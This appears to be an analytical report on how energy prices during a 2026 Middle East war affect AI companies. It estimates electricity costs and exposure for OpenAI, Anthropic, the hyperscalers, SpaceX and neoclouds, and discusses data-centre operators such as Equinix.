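Discussing the war in the *EQIX Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Equinix's chief financial officer, Olivier Leonetti, said the company had hedged more than 90 percent of its energy costs for 2026 and expected minimal impact that year even if prices stayed high. It was hedging later years gradually, as it usually does.

If the war had ended in June, a company in this position could have ignored it. The longer war raises the company's costs because it had not yet bought part of its power for 2027 and beyond when prices rose. European gas prices were at their highest since 2022 in late October, which made it a bad time to fix prices for the following year.

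The cost of a new hedge depends on the price for future delivery, which can be well below today's price if traders expect the shortage to end. The price of a 2029 contract might therefore have risen little even when power for next week was very expensive. That is less certain because Qatar's damaged plant is not due back in service until mid-2029.

Hedging can also prolong a shock. A company that fixes its price for three years at the peak keeps paying that price after the market falls, while an unhedged competitor gets cheaper power immediately.

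Equinix's results so far fit Leonetti's prediction. According to its *Investor Relations* page, Equinix has raised its full-year guidance for three quarters in a row and now expects revenue to grow by about 12 percent. But this is weak evidence about power costs, because strong demand for data centres could have hidden a moderate increase.

### Whether volatility does more harm than a high price

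Judging by the arithmetic, the level of energy costs matters more to a large AI data centre than whether it can predict them. Beaufils argues that, for companies, predictability matters more.

Colossus 1 would use about 3.6 million MWh a year at full power. A permanent rise from $80 to $120 per MWh would add $143 million to its yearly cost, or about 4 percent. If the price were $120 for half the year and $40 for the other half, the yearly bill would be the same as at a constant $80. The owner would pay $71 million extra in the expensive months and save the same amount in the cheap ones. If the owner could move some work to the cheap months, the bill would fall.

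The owner could also avoid the swings by signing a fixed-price contract. If the contract cost 10 percent more than the expected average of $80, it would add $29 million a year, a fifth of the cost of the permanent rise. No contract can protect the owner from a high price once sellers expect it to last.

Volatility does more damage to a company with little cash, large debts and fixed selling prices, because such a company may not survive until prices fall again. Competition can make this worse. A permanent rise in a region's power prices gives every local company a reason to charge more, but when a temporary spike hits only companies without hedges, they can't raise their prices without losing customers to hedged competitors. Beaufils's claim is plausible for these companies, but he applies it to AI in general.

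He also says that businesses will struggle to plan their use of AI if they can't predict its running cost more than 18 months ahead. Electricity adds little to that uncertainty because it is a small part of the price of tokens.

### What the Ratepayer Protection Pledge requires

Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 24 February, four days before the first strikes on Iran, and seven companies signed it on 4 March, four days after them. w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* names them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The aim is to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the signatories will:

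- build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity that their data centres need
- pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure that serves those data centres
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- invest in local communities
- coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

Virginia's regulator had already approved a separate rate class in November 2025 for customers that need 25 MW or more, starting on 1 January 2027, as WYDaily's *SCC Creates New Class for Large-Scale Energy Users* (2025) reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part in the case, according to the final order of the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025).

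The pledge has no binding enforcement and no agreed method for deciding whether a company has paid enough, as Power Magazine points out. In July, the White House announced more than 200 additional signatories, including utilities, developers and states. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that energy experts doubted the pledge would do much to protect consumers.

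The agreements that the White House now credits to the pledge also differ in which costs the companies cover. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) reports that Google and Oracle cover their full energy and capacity costs in Michigan, while the entry for Meta in Louisiana mentions only the cost of connecting the company's data centre.

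Even a company that keeps every promise can raise other people's bills by competing with them for gas and transformers. Crooks notes that a utility can't assign that increase to a particular data centre.

The pledge's promise to pay for unused power is risky because it turns part of the power bill into a fixed cost, which hurts most if demand for AI falls short. Memorandum's *How The Iran Conflict Is Threatening AI’s Power Grid* calls the pledge an open-ended financial commitment made at the wrong moment, because war in the Middle East sets energy prices. That overstates the war's effect in the United States, where gas became cheaper.

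### Own gas plants

Signatories can meet the pledge with any kind of power plant, and their choice determines how much gas prices matter to them. The Information noted in March that the companies were using solar, wind and batteries despite Trump's campaign against renewable energy. Those sources need no fuel, while a company that builds gas turbines has to buy gas for as long as it runs them.

The developer Crusoe, one of the White House's examples, powers a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely with its own gas plants and batteries. If the campus ran at full power all year and its turbines had a heat rate of 9 MMBtu per MWh, it would burn about 71 million MMBtu of gas. Each $1 increase in the price per MMBtu would add about $71 million to the yearly fuel bill. The fuel would cost $208 million a year at this summer's average Henry Hub price and $2 billion at October's European price.

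Gas prices affect a utility's customers less because the utility has other sources of power. If gas doubled from $3 to $6 per MMBtu, electricity from Crusoe's turbines would cost $27 more per MWh. A utility that got 40 percent of its power from gas plants with a heat rate of 7 MMBtu per MWh would need to collect only $8.40 more per MWh.

A data centre that runs its own gas turbines is exposed to the local gas price. Gas in West Texas is often cheaper than at Henry Hub, because pipelines can't carry away all the gas that the oil wells produce. But during the February 2021 freeze, gas in Texas briefly cost more than $100 per MMBtu. A data centre with no other supply has to pay such a price or shut down, unless it has stored gas or fixed the price beforehand.

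In 2026, owning a gas plant was mostly an advantage in the United States. Power in PJM became much more expensive, while gas was cheap for most of the year. A data centre with its own turbines avoided much of the increase in grid charges. It could also profit from high power prices if it had electricity to spare. A statement in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) predicts that AI companies will sell their excess power to the grid.

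The plants are expensive, however. *US Natural Gas Power Costs Hit 17-Year High* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the investment bank Lazard's finding that power from American gas plants, measured over a plant's lifetime, cost more in 2026 than at any time in at least 17 years. It attributes this to construction and operating costs as well as fuel. According to Crooks, Wood Mackenzie's analysts consider a grid connection cheaper and more reliable in most cases, and recommend on-site power mainly to companies that would otherwise wait too long to be connected.

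## OpenAI and Anthropic: many users, thin margins and rented computers

Electricity probably made up only 4 to 6 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, or $300 million to $500 million, and little more than 1 percent of its total spending. Even free electricity would therefore only slightly reduce OpenAI's large losses, although ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users made it the obvious example of a company that an energy shock would hurt.

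### OpenAI's users and accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. By early December, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

The number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated 1.1 billion monthly users around the middle of the year, according to MITSMR Middle East's *OpenAI's Cash Burn and Shrinking Market Share Reflect a Maturing AI Industry*.

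OpenAI's finances are harder to check than Anthropic's. *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a share offering in June and announced the filing only because it expected the news to leak. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing in 2026. The available figures therefore come from leaked documents, press reports and analysts.

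In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Inference accounted for $8.4 billion, a quarter of the spending. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, gives a projection of $14.1 billion in inference costs for 2026 and a gross margin of 33 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. A 33 percent margin on $13 billion of revenue implies direct costs of $8.7 billion, which is consistent with the $8.4 billion inference figure and means that inference must be nearly all of the direct cost.

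OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, MITSMR Middle East reports. At that rate it would burn almost $15 billion in a year, close to the $14 billion projection that Beaufils cited in March. In September, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected from 2026 to 2030 to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, and that the $122 billion it raised in March could run out by 2028.

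### An estimate of the power bill

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computers can draw, but it hasn't published an electricity bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts this capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

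Half of 1.9 GW, running at full power all year, would use 8.3 million MWh. At $60 per MWh, a little above the American wholesale average, that electricity would cost about $500 million, or 6 percent of the $8.4 billion inference cost.

If the price then rose by 41 percent, the increase EIA expects in PJM this year, OpenAI's inference would cost another $205 million a year, or 23 cents for each of its 900 million weekly users.

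Most of the weak points in this estimate make it too high:

- OpenAI had 1.9 GW only at the end of the year. If its capacity grew steadily from 0.6 GW, the average was 1.25 GW and the bill was about $330 million, or 3.9 percent of inference cost.
- Servers rarely run at full power. At the 70 percent that Oviedo and colleagues give for inference, the bill falls by almost a third.
- The 41 percent applies to one region, and the war caused little of it. The average increase that EIA expects across American trading hubs is 11 percent, which would add $55 million to the $500 million bill.
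- Long contracts fix the price of much of the power. In its 2026 report on AI, the IEA expects power purchase agreements to cover more than half of data centres' electricity demand by 2027, according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*.

This estimate could be too low. Large American customers pay closer to $80 per MWh once delivery is included, and using that price would raise every bill here by a third. OpenAI's 1.9 GW may also exclude cooling, which could add up to 20 percent.

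The biggest uncertainty is the assumption that inference and research use equal amounts of power. It is based on what OpenAI spent, but a dollar of research computing may not use as much electricity as a dollar of inference. If the split were 60 to 40 in either direction, the bill would change by a fifth.

### The same estimate for 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If its capacity also triples, as it did in each of the two previous years, it will reach 5.7 GW by the end of December and average 3.8 GW over the year.

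The share of this that goes to inference is less clear. The projected inference cost of $14.1 billion is 28 percent of $50 billion, so research would take a much larger share than in 2025. But the projection may be out of date because demand grew quickly during the year. If inference still takes half, it will cost $25 billion. The table shows both cases at $60 per MWh. The cost per user is based on 900 million weekly users for 2025 and 1.2 billion for 2026.

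| Case | Power for inference | Electricity cost | Share of inference cost | Extra cost if power rises 41 percent | Extra per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, capacity at year end | 0.95 GW | $500 million | 5.9 percent | $205 million | 23 cents |
| 2025, average capacity | 0.63 GW | $330 million | 3.9 percent | $135 million | 15 cents |
| 2026, inference takes 28 percent | 1.07 GW | $560 million | 4.0 percent | $230 million | 19 cents |
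| 2026, inference takes half | 1.9 GW | $1 billion | 4.0 percent | $410 million | 34 cents |

The share stays at about 4 percent in the last three cases because the computing budget and the power capacity grow together. At $80 per MWh it would be 5.3 percent, close to electricity's share of the rent for an H100 that rents for $2 an hour. The estimates from OpenAI's total power and from a single chip therefore agree, although they use almost entirely different data.

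If a much larger shock raised the power price for all the inference in the 28 percent case from $80 to $200 per MWh, OpenAI's computing would cost $1.1 billion more a year, or 8 percent of the projected inference cost. For that to happen, nearly all the inference would have to run in places like Singapore or Britain, on unhedged power, in hours when expensive gas sets the price, but OpenAI's largest sites are in the United States.

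### Why users are a poor measure of electricity use

Between February and early December, ChatGPT's weekly users increased by a third, while OpenAI's computing budget for the year tripled. Electricity use evidently depends much more on what people do with AI than on how many people use it.

The IEA estimates that a query to a leading chatbot uses about 0.34 Wh, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. If each of 900 million weekly users sent ten short queries a day, they would use 1.1 million MWh a year, which would cost $67 million at $60 per MWh. That is a fifth of the electricity use estimated for average capacity in 2025. Each user would have to send about 50 queries a day to reach the full estimate.

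The rest must go to longer reasoning, images, coding agents, businesses that buy tokens, and idle servers. The IEA also finds that ordinary chatbot queries account for a shrinking share of AI's electricity demand, and that nobody has good data on how much electricity the other uses need.

Anthropic's assistant Claude had 10.3 percent of the world market for AI assistants by the end of May, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's 46.4 percent, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by MITSMR Middle East. But Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used computing equal to 1.19 million H100s, more than two thirds of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Both computing estimates are uncertain by about 30 percent or more, which is not enough to explain the difference between these two ratios.

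### Who pays for the free users

Users still matter to OpenAI's finances because most of them pay nothing. In December, at least 100 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users paid, so up to 92 percent used ChatGPT for free. OpenAI can't charge free users more when power costs rise, so subscribers, business customers, advertisers or investors have to cover the increase.

The extra cost would be small for each subscriber. If 100 million paying users covered the extra $230 million from the 28 percent case, each would pay $2.30 more a year, or 19 cents a month, compared with $20 a month for the standard subscription. OpenAI had about 59 million paying users in February. Divided among them, the $205 million in the year-end estimate for 2025 would have been about 29 cents each a month.

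OpenAI also earns money from free users through advertising, though not much yet. Sacra put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year by August, which is about 90 cents for each of its 1.1 billion free users. An extra electricity cost of 19 cents per user would take about a fifth of that. The extra cost for a free user would be lower, because the 19 cents is an average that includes heavy users of coding agents.

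OpenAI can also spend less on free users by limiting their usage or giving them a smaller model. In October, its small model GPT-6 Luna cost developers $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but with a twentyfold difference, switching models would save OpenAI much more than any likely rise in electricity prices would add. However, users might leave for Google, which can fund free AI with its search advertising revenue.

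### What a thin margin does to a small increase

A 41 percent rise in power prices would raise OpenAI's inference cost by 1.6 percent if electricity makes up 4 percent of it. With a gross margin of 33 percent, each dollar of gross profit comes with about two dollars of direct costs, so the same rise would cut gross profit by 3.3 percent. With a margin of 10 percent, it would cut gross profit by 14 percent. Thin margins do magnify the effect of higher power prices, as the March commentators worried, but OpenAI's gross margin isn't thin enough for this to do much harm, since it would fall from 33 percent to about 32.

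OpenAI loses money overall because research, salaries and new capacity cost far more than its gross profit, so higher costs mean it has to raise money sooner. The $278 billion shortfall it projects averages $56 billion a year, or about $150 million a day. An extra $230 million in costs equals about a day and a half of that shortfall.

Mawson lists thin margins among OpenAI's problems, along with a deal that gives Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. A fifth of OpenAI's $13 billion revenue in 2025 would be $2.6 billion, more than ten times the extra electricity cost in the first estimate. According to Sacra, a revised agreement limits total payments to Microsoft to $38 billion through 2030, about $97 billion less than the companies had expected under the old terms. That reduction is about 170 times the estimated $560 million cost of OpenAI's inference electricity this year.

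### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic filed publicly for a share offering on 26 October. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, includes audited and unaudited accounts of a kind that OpenAI has not yet had to disclose. An amendment on 2 November added accounts for the third quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
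|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $567 million loss |

The cost column covers research and training as well as inference, so it doesn't give a gross margin, as Sacra's *Anthropic* notes. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. If that is right, the 1.6 percent rise in costs would remove 2 percent of Anthropic's gross profit, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's.

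Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses that pay for what they use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in 79 percent of its revenue and subscriptions 21 percent. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year accounted for 74 percent of that year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. When a large customer runs more coding agents, Anthropic needs more computing but also earns more. The cost of serving users who pay nothing is a much smaller problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

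If electricity is 4 percent of Anthropic's computing cost, as at OpenAI, Anthropic's filing implies a power bill of about $395 million for the third quarter. That would pay for a constant 3 GW at $60 per MWh. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic had only about 1.3 GW at the end of 2025, so 4 percent is probably too high unless its capacity has more than doubled since. Electricity is also a smaller share of what Anthropic pays SpaceX, an estimated 2.8 percent if power costs $80 per MWh.

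Even with the 4 percent figure, a 41 percent rise in power prices would cost Anthropic only about $160 million a quarter, or 1 percent of revenue. That would have lowered its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, from 15 percent to 14.

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The short-term computing costs "significantly more" than computing under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Higher power prices could account for some of that difference, but not much. If electricity is 4 percent of the rent, doubling its price raises the rent by 4 percent.

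Competition also cost Anthropic almost four times the $160 million that electricity could have. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's margins at first improved after Beaufils wrote in March that high inference costs were squeezing them. Its spending on computing fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed more chips than its long contracts supplied.

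### How much protection renting gives

Olson thought the labs were better protected than the hyperscalers because the labs don't own the server farms, their business customers are unlikely to leave, and they can delay training. The ownership argument is the strongest. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the rent is fixed, the owner pays for any rise in the power bill until the contract ends.

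How long that protection lasts depends on the contract. Short-term contracts supplied about half of Anthropic's computing, by cost, in the third quarter. The owner of the computers can pass on a higher power price within months, in the next short-term contract. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how fast rents can rise for a lab that needs capacity immediately, although the cause was a shortage of chips and data centres rather than power prices.

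OpenAI's own projects also expose it more directly to electricity costs. Under its Stargate programme, it plans 10 GW of American data centres with several partners. Crusoe and two investment firms are developing the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle supplies the cloud service, so OpenAI is still a customer there. In Ohio, however, OpenAI has leased a whole campus. Sacra, citing The Information, reports that the lease is worth more than $100 billion and that Nvidia guarantees it.

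A tenant that leases a whole campus often pays for the electricity it uses. The terms of the Ohio lease are not public, but if they pass electricity costs through to OpenAI, it would pay the full amount of any rise in power prices. Ohio is also part of PJM, where wholesale prices have risen most this year. OpenAI's promises under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge add to its exposure. Olson's description of OpenAI as not directly exposed to energy costs was roughly accurate in March, but will become less accurate as these sites open.

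Anthropic is moving in the same direction more cautiously. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing from partners that find the land, buildings and power and run the data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic expects this to be cheaper in the long run than renting from cloud companies that also compete with it. Forlini does not report who would pay if the partners' electricity became more expensive.

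### Business customers can leave, but they stayed

Olson called the labs' business contracts "sticky" and expected customers to keep them through the war. But Anthropic's filing shows that many of its contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic owed its own suppliers $69.8 billion over the following 12 months and about $895 billion in total through 2045.

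Customers can also switch suppliers easily. Sacra writes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model does a task better. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI in 2026 after Anthropic launched a competing product.

Olson's prediction still came true. At the end of September, seven months into the war, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Most were free to leave, so they evidently stayed because they wanted more AI. That demand protects Anthropic from a distant war, but customers could still leave for a better model.

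Contracts that bind customers would make Anthropic more exposed to energy prices. It has been offering lower token prices to businesses that commit to a minimum amount for several years. These deals make revenue more predictable, but if the token price is fixed, Anthropic can't raise it when computing becomes more expensive. With usage-based sales at list prices, Anthropic can change the price, but the customer can leave.

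### Whether labs can delay training

Olson's argument that labs can delay training rests on her view that it uses much more energy than inference. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that the IEA now finds AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". Companies can't delay inference, so across AI as a whole they could postpone only the smaller part of the power bill.

The labs differ from the rest of the industry because they develop models for everyone else to use. Research took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and may take more than 70 percent this year. Olson's argument therefore fits OpenAI better than the IEA's finding suggests. But the long training runs she describes are only part of that research. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and less to the final training of released models.

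Delaying training also saves little money for a lab that rents. If OpenAI pays a fixed fee for a cluster of chips and leaves them idle, the owner's power bill falls but OpenAI's fee stays the same. Training is worth postponing only where the lab pays for the electricity itself or can cancel the rental. The more a lab's rental contracts protect it from energy prices, the less it gains by delaying. It could use the idle chips for inference, but only if it had customers waiting for more capacity.

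A lab that stopped training to save electricity would risk losing customers to its competitors. ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell from more than half to 46.4 percent in the four months to the end of May, while Google's Gemini reached 27.7 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes part of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to models that were less useful in practice than its rivals'.

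By a rough calculation, even a small loss of revenue would cancel the savings. Suppose OpenAI stopped all its research computing for three months in 2026, with power at $85 per MWh after a 41 percent rise, and the computers' owners passed on every dollar they saved. With 72 percent of its average 3.8 GW idle, OpenAI would save about 6 million MWh, worth $510 million. That is about 8 percent of its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, and a lab that fell three months behind could lose customers for more than one quarter.

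One advantage of training when energy is expensive is that a lab can move it to any region with enough chips and cheap power. Data centres tend to cluster near cities and fibre-optic networks, a pattern the IEA thinks is persistent, so inference is more likely to run where land and electricity are already scarce. Olson saw inference as the easier load to manage because it is spread over many places, but some of those places have the most expensive power.

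## Cloud owners, chip renters and operators in Europe and Asia: who is more exposed

Power prices in 2026 hurt small AI companies most if they ran chips where imported gas sets the price of electricity, bought power at market prices and had thin profit margins. The biggest AI companies were mostly not in that position. Amazon's cloud business became more profitable during the war.

A company's exposure depends largely on where its data centres are, how it buys power, how large its profit margins are and whether it can raise prices. Inference volume is a much worse predictor, because revenue usually grows with it.

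Suppose one company runs a 1,000 MW data centre in the United States, another runs a 50 MW data centre in Singapore, and neither has hedged. The American company's power price rises by $5 per MWh, about the average American increase in 2026. The Singaporean company's rises by $120 per MWh, roughly what the price of LNG in October implies. The American company pays $44 million more a year and the Singaporean company pays $53 million more, although it uses a twentieth of the electricity. If both spend as much per megawatt as the owner of Colossus 1, total costs rise by about 0.5 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Singapore.

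### The hyperscalers

The table compares the five hyperscalers. Amazon's margin is for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), from April to June 2026. The other four margins are for each company as a whole, in its last full financial year before the war.

| Company | Power supply | Operating margin | Ability to raise prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Many wind and solar contracts, and its own energy developer, Intersect | 32 percent | Good in the cloud, poor for free services |
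| Microsoft | Many wind and solar contracts, and nuclear power from Three Mile Island once it restarts | 46 percent | Good when contracts come up for renewal |
| Amazon | Many wind and solar contracts, and nuclear power in Pennsylvania | 39 percent | Good, except for computing it has already sold |
| Meta | Wind, solar and nuclear contracts, but new gas plants for its Louisiana campus | 41 percent | Poor, because users pay nothing |
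| Oracle | Partly gas plants on site, as at Abilene | 31 percent | Limited by long contracts with OpenAI |

All five have most of their computing in the United States, where gas became cheaper. But they also own data centres in Europe and Asia, so the war raised market prices for some of their power.

AWS earned $16.6 billion on revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter, Fortune (2026) reports. Its margin rose to 39.4 percent from 32.9 percent a year earlier. These results are weak evidence of how expensive power affects a cloud company, because wholesale energy in April and June cost about the same as in 2025 in PJM, the grid that serves AWS's large cluster in northern Virginia. But a margin this large could absorb a much bigger rise in power prices.

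Suppose AWS used a constant 10 GW, more than five times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and had no hedges. A 41 percent rise in its electricity price from $80 per MWh would cost it about $720 million a quarter and lower its margin to 37.7 percent. A rise to $200 per MWh at every site would cost $2.6 billion a quarter and lower the margin to 33.2 percent, which is still slightly higher than it was a year earlier.

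Amazon has protection against higher power prices. Its operating income in the same quarter included roughly $1.2 billion of one-time benefits from tariff refunds and a gain on energy contracts, according to VectorShift's (2026) summary of the earnings call. A contract to buy power at a fixed price becomes more valuable when expected market prices rise, and accounting rules can require the company to report the increase as income. The summary doesn't give the size of the energy gain or the region it came from, so we can't tell whether the war caused it.

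In April, Amazon listed energy prices among many factors that could materially affect its results, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). This is weak evidence about its data centres, because Amazon also runs one of the world's largest delivery networks, and diesel prices rose far more than American electricity prices did.

AWS can't easily charge more for what it has already sold. Its customers have committed to $496 billion of future purchases, equal to almost three years of revenue at the current rate. If those contracts fix the price of computing, Amazon bears any rise in the cost of power until they end.

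Google's energy managers have been more concerned with getting power than with its price. On an investor call on 12 November, Google's head of energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said the company's strategy now has three imperatives: speed, scale and delivery certainty (Alphabet, 2026). She said that buying Intersect, which develops energy projects and data centres, helped Google meet them. Google can also use less electricity when the grid is short of power, which is called demand response. This would let it avoid some of the most expensive hours.

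Google's efficiency gains have lowered the cost of serving its models by much more than the war is likely to raise it. Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent in 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. An answer that cost $1 to serve at the start of that year would have cost 22 cents by the end. If electricity then rose from $80 to $200 per MWh, and made up the same share of Google's costs as it does at Colossus 1, the cost would rise to about 25 cents.

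Meta and Oracle have less room to pass on costs. Meta gives its AI assistant away and earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it would have to pay for more expensive power out of its large profit. Oracle is the weakest of the five. In the year to May 2025 it spent slightly more on buildings and equipment than its operations generated in cash, and it has since borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI.

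### Whether Olson was right about the hyperscalers

In March, Olson wrote in a column reprinted by The Star that the hyperscalers were more at risk than the labs because their data centres depend on natural gas, and that the infrastructure business would look more fragile the longer the war lasted. Nine months later, American gas is cheaper than before the war and AWS is growing faster than it has in years.

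Olson's ranking may still be right. Electricity is a larger share of an owner's costs than of a lab's rent, and an owner that rents out computing at a fixed price bears the whole increase. In the example above, the 41 percent rise would take about 4 percent of AWS's operating profit but 2 to 3 percent of the labs' gross profit, and the labs would lose that only if their suppliers passed the increase on. But OpenAI has no operating profit to absorb even a small increase, so the difference between the two groups is too small to support a prediction that the war would split the AI industry. Olson's concern about money from the Gulf doesn't depend on electricity prices.

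Some hyperscalers also suffered physical damage, which power contracts can't prevent. The Information reports that drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in the first weeks of the war, and Epoch AI reports that Iran also attacked Oracle's data centres there. None of these sites was an AI data centre, but the attacks on Amazon's sites interrupted its cloud services.

Dependence on gas could matter more in the next decade. American data centres could burn more gas by 2035 than Germany and Japan combined (Hale, 2026, *US data center natural gas consumption could surpass Germany and Japan combined*). If the Henry Hub gas price rose to about $5 by then, as Wood Mackenzie expects, the extra $14 per MWh for gas would raise the total costs of a data centre like Colossus 1 by about 1.5 percent.

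### SpaceX and its gas turbines

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and rents computing to two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google. Few AI companies depend on gas as directly. Its Colossus site in Tennessee uses single-cycle turbines, according to Crooks. These release their hot exhaust instead of using it to make more electricity, so they burn more gas per MWh than a large power plant.

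The table shows what gas for such turbines would cost, assuming they need 10 MMBtu per MWh and supply all of the estimated 590 MW behind Anthropic's contract.

| Gas price per MMBtu | Yearly fuel cost | Share of Anthropic's $15 billion yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| $2.93, Henry Hub in summer 2026 | $150 million | 1 percent |
| $6, about twice that price | $310 million | 2 percent |
| $28.51, TTF in October 2026 | $1.5 billion | 10 percent |

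Anthropic pays SpaceX a flat fee, so SpaceX would bear any rise in gas prices that it hasn't hedged. That would place it among the companies most exposed to gas as a fuel. But its fuel became cheaper in 2026, and even at European gas prices, fuel would have cost only a tenth of the fee. The main danger is a winter storm like Fern, whose effect would last a week rather than a year.

### Neoclouds

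When power prices rise, a neocloud can lose a much larger share of its profit than Amazon, even if both own the same chips and pay the same price for power. The table shows this for an H100 that runs at full power all year and rents for a fixed $2 an hour, with no hedge against power prices.

| Profit margin before the rise | Profit lost if power rises 41 percent from $80 | Profit lost if power rises from $80 to $200 |
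|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 23 percent | 86 percent |
| 39 percent | 6 percent | 22 percent |

The 10 percent margin is hypothetical, and some neoclouds make no profit after interest. In April, Epoch AI described some of them as reportedly on somewhat shaky financial footing. Neoclouds also have to pay their lenders on time, so they can't wait out a bad year as easily as Amazon can. CoreWeave's power purchase agreements give it some protection.

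The shortage of computing capacity has helped neoclouds. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI companies take new data centre space as soon as it is built, and that vacancies worldwide are still shrinking. A neocloud whose contracts are about to end can therefore charge a higher rent. One that has rented out its chips for several years at a fixed price has to wait until those contracts end, when the chips will be older and worth less.

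A neocloud's exposure also depends on where it operates. CoreWeave operates mainly in the United States, while Nebius and Nscale, two of the best-known European neoclouds, chose Finland and northern Norway for some of their first large sites. The bank MUFG (2026) notes in a review of the European market that the Nordic countries have plenty of cheap hydropower, little grid congestion and air cold enough to cool servers directly. A neocloud in Norway can therefore be less exposed to the war than one in New Jersey is to rising PJM prices.

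### What operators in Europe reported

European electricity was far more expensive than American or Chinese electricity before the war. High energy costs had already closed heavy-industry factories, according to Energy Connects' *Energy Price Shock From Iran War Exposes Europe’s Weakness* (2026). Data centres kept expanding in the same countries because electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of computing than of making steel or fertiliser.

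Equinix provides the most detailed accounts of what happened next because it reports results by region. The table uses figures from its half-year accounts. The margin is adjusted EBITDA, roughly profit before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of revenue.

| Region, first half of 2026 | Increase in utility costs from a year earlier | Increase as a share of revenue | Margin, 2025 | Margin, 2026 |
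|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | $26 million | 1.1 percent | 45 percent | 49 percent |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | $19 million | 1.1 percent | 51 percent | 53 percent |
| Asia-Pacific | $13 million | 1.2 percent | 54 percent | 57 percent |

Equinix's utility costs rose about as much relative to revenue in the Americas, where gas became cheaper, as in Europe and Asia, where it became much more expensive. Equinix attributes the European increase mainly to renewable energy costs, and part of the increase in the Americas to customers using more power. A weaker dollar also made European costs higher in dollar terms. Any effect of the war on Equinix's power bill by June was too small to stand out, as should be the case with Leonetti's hedges.

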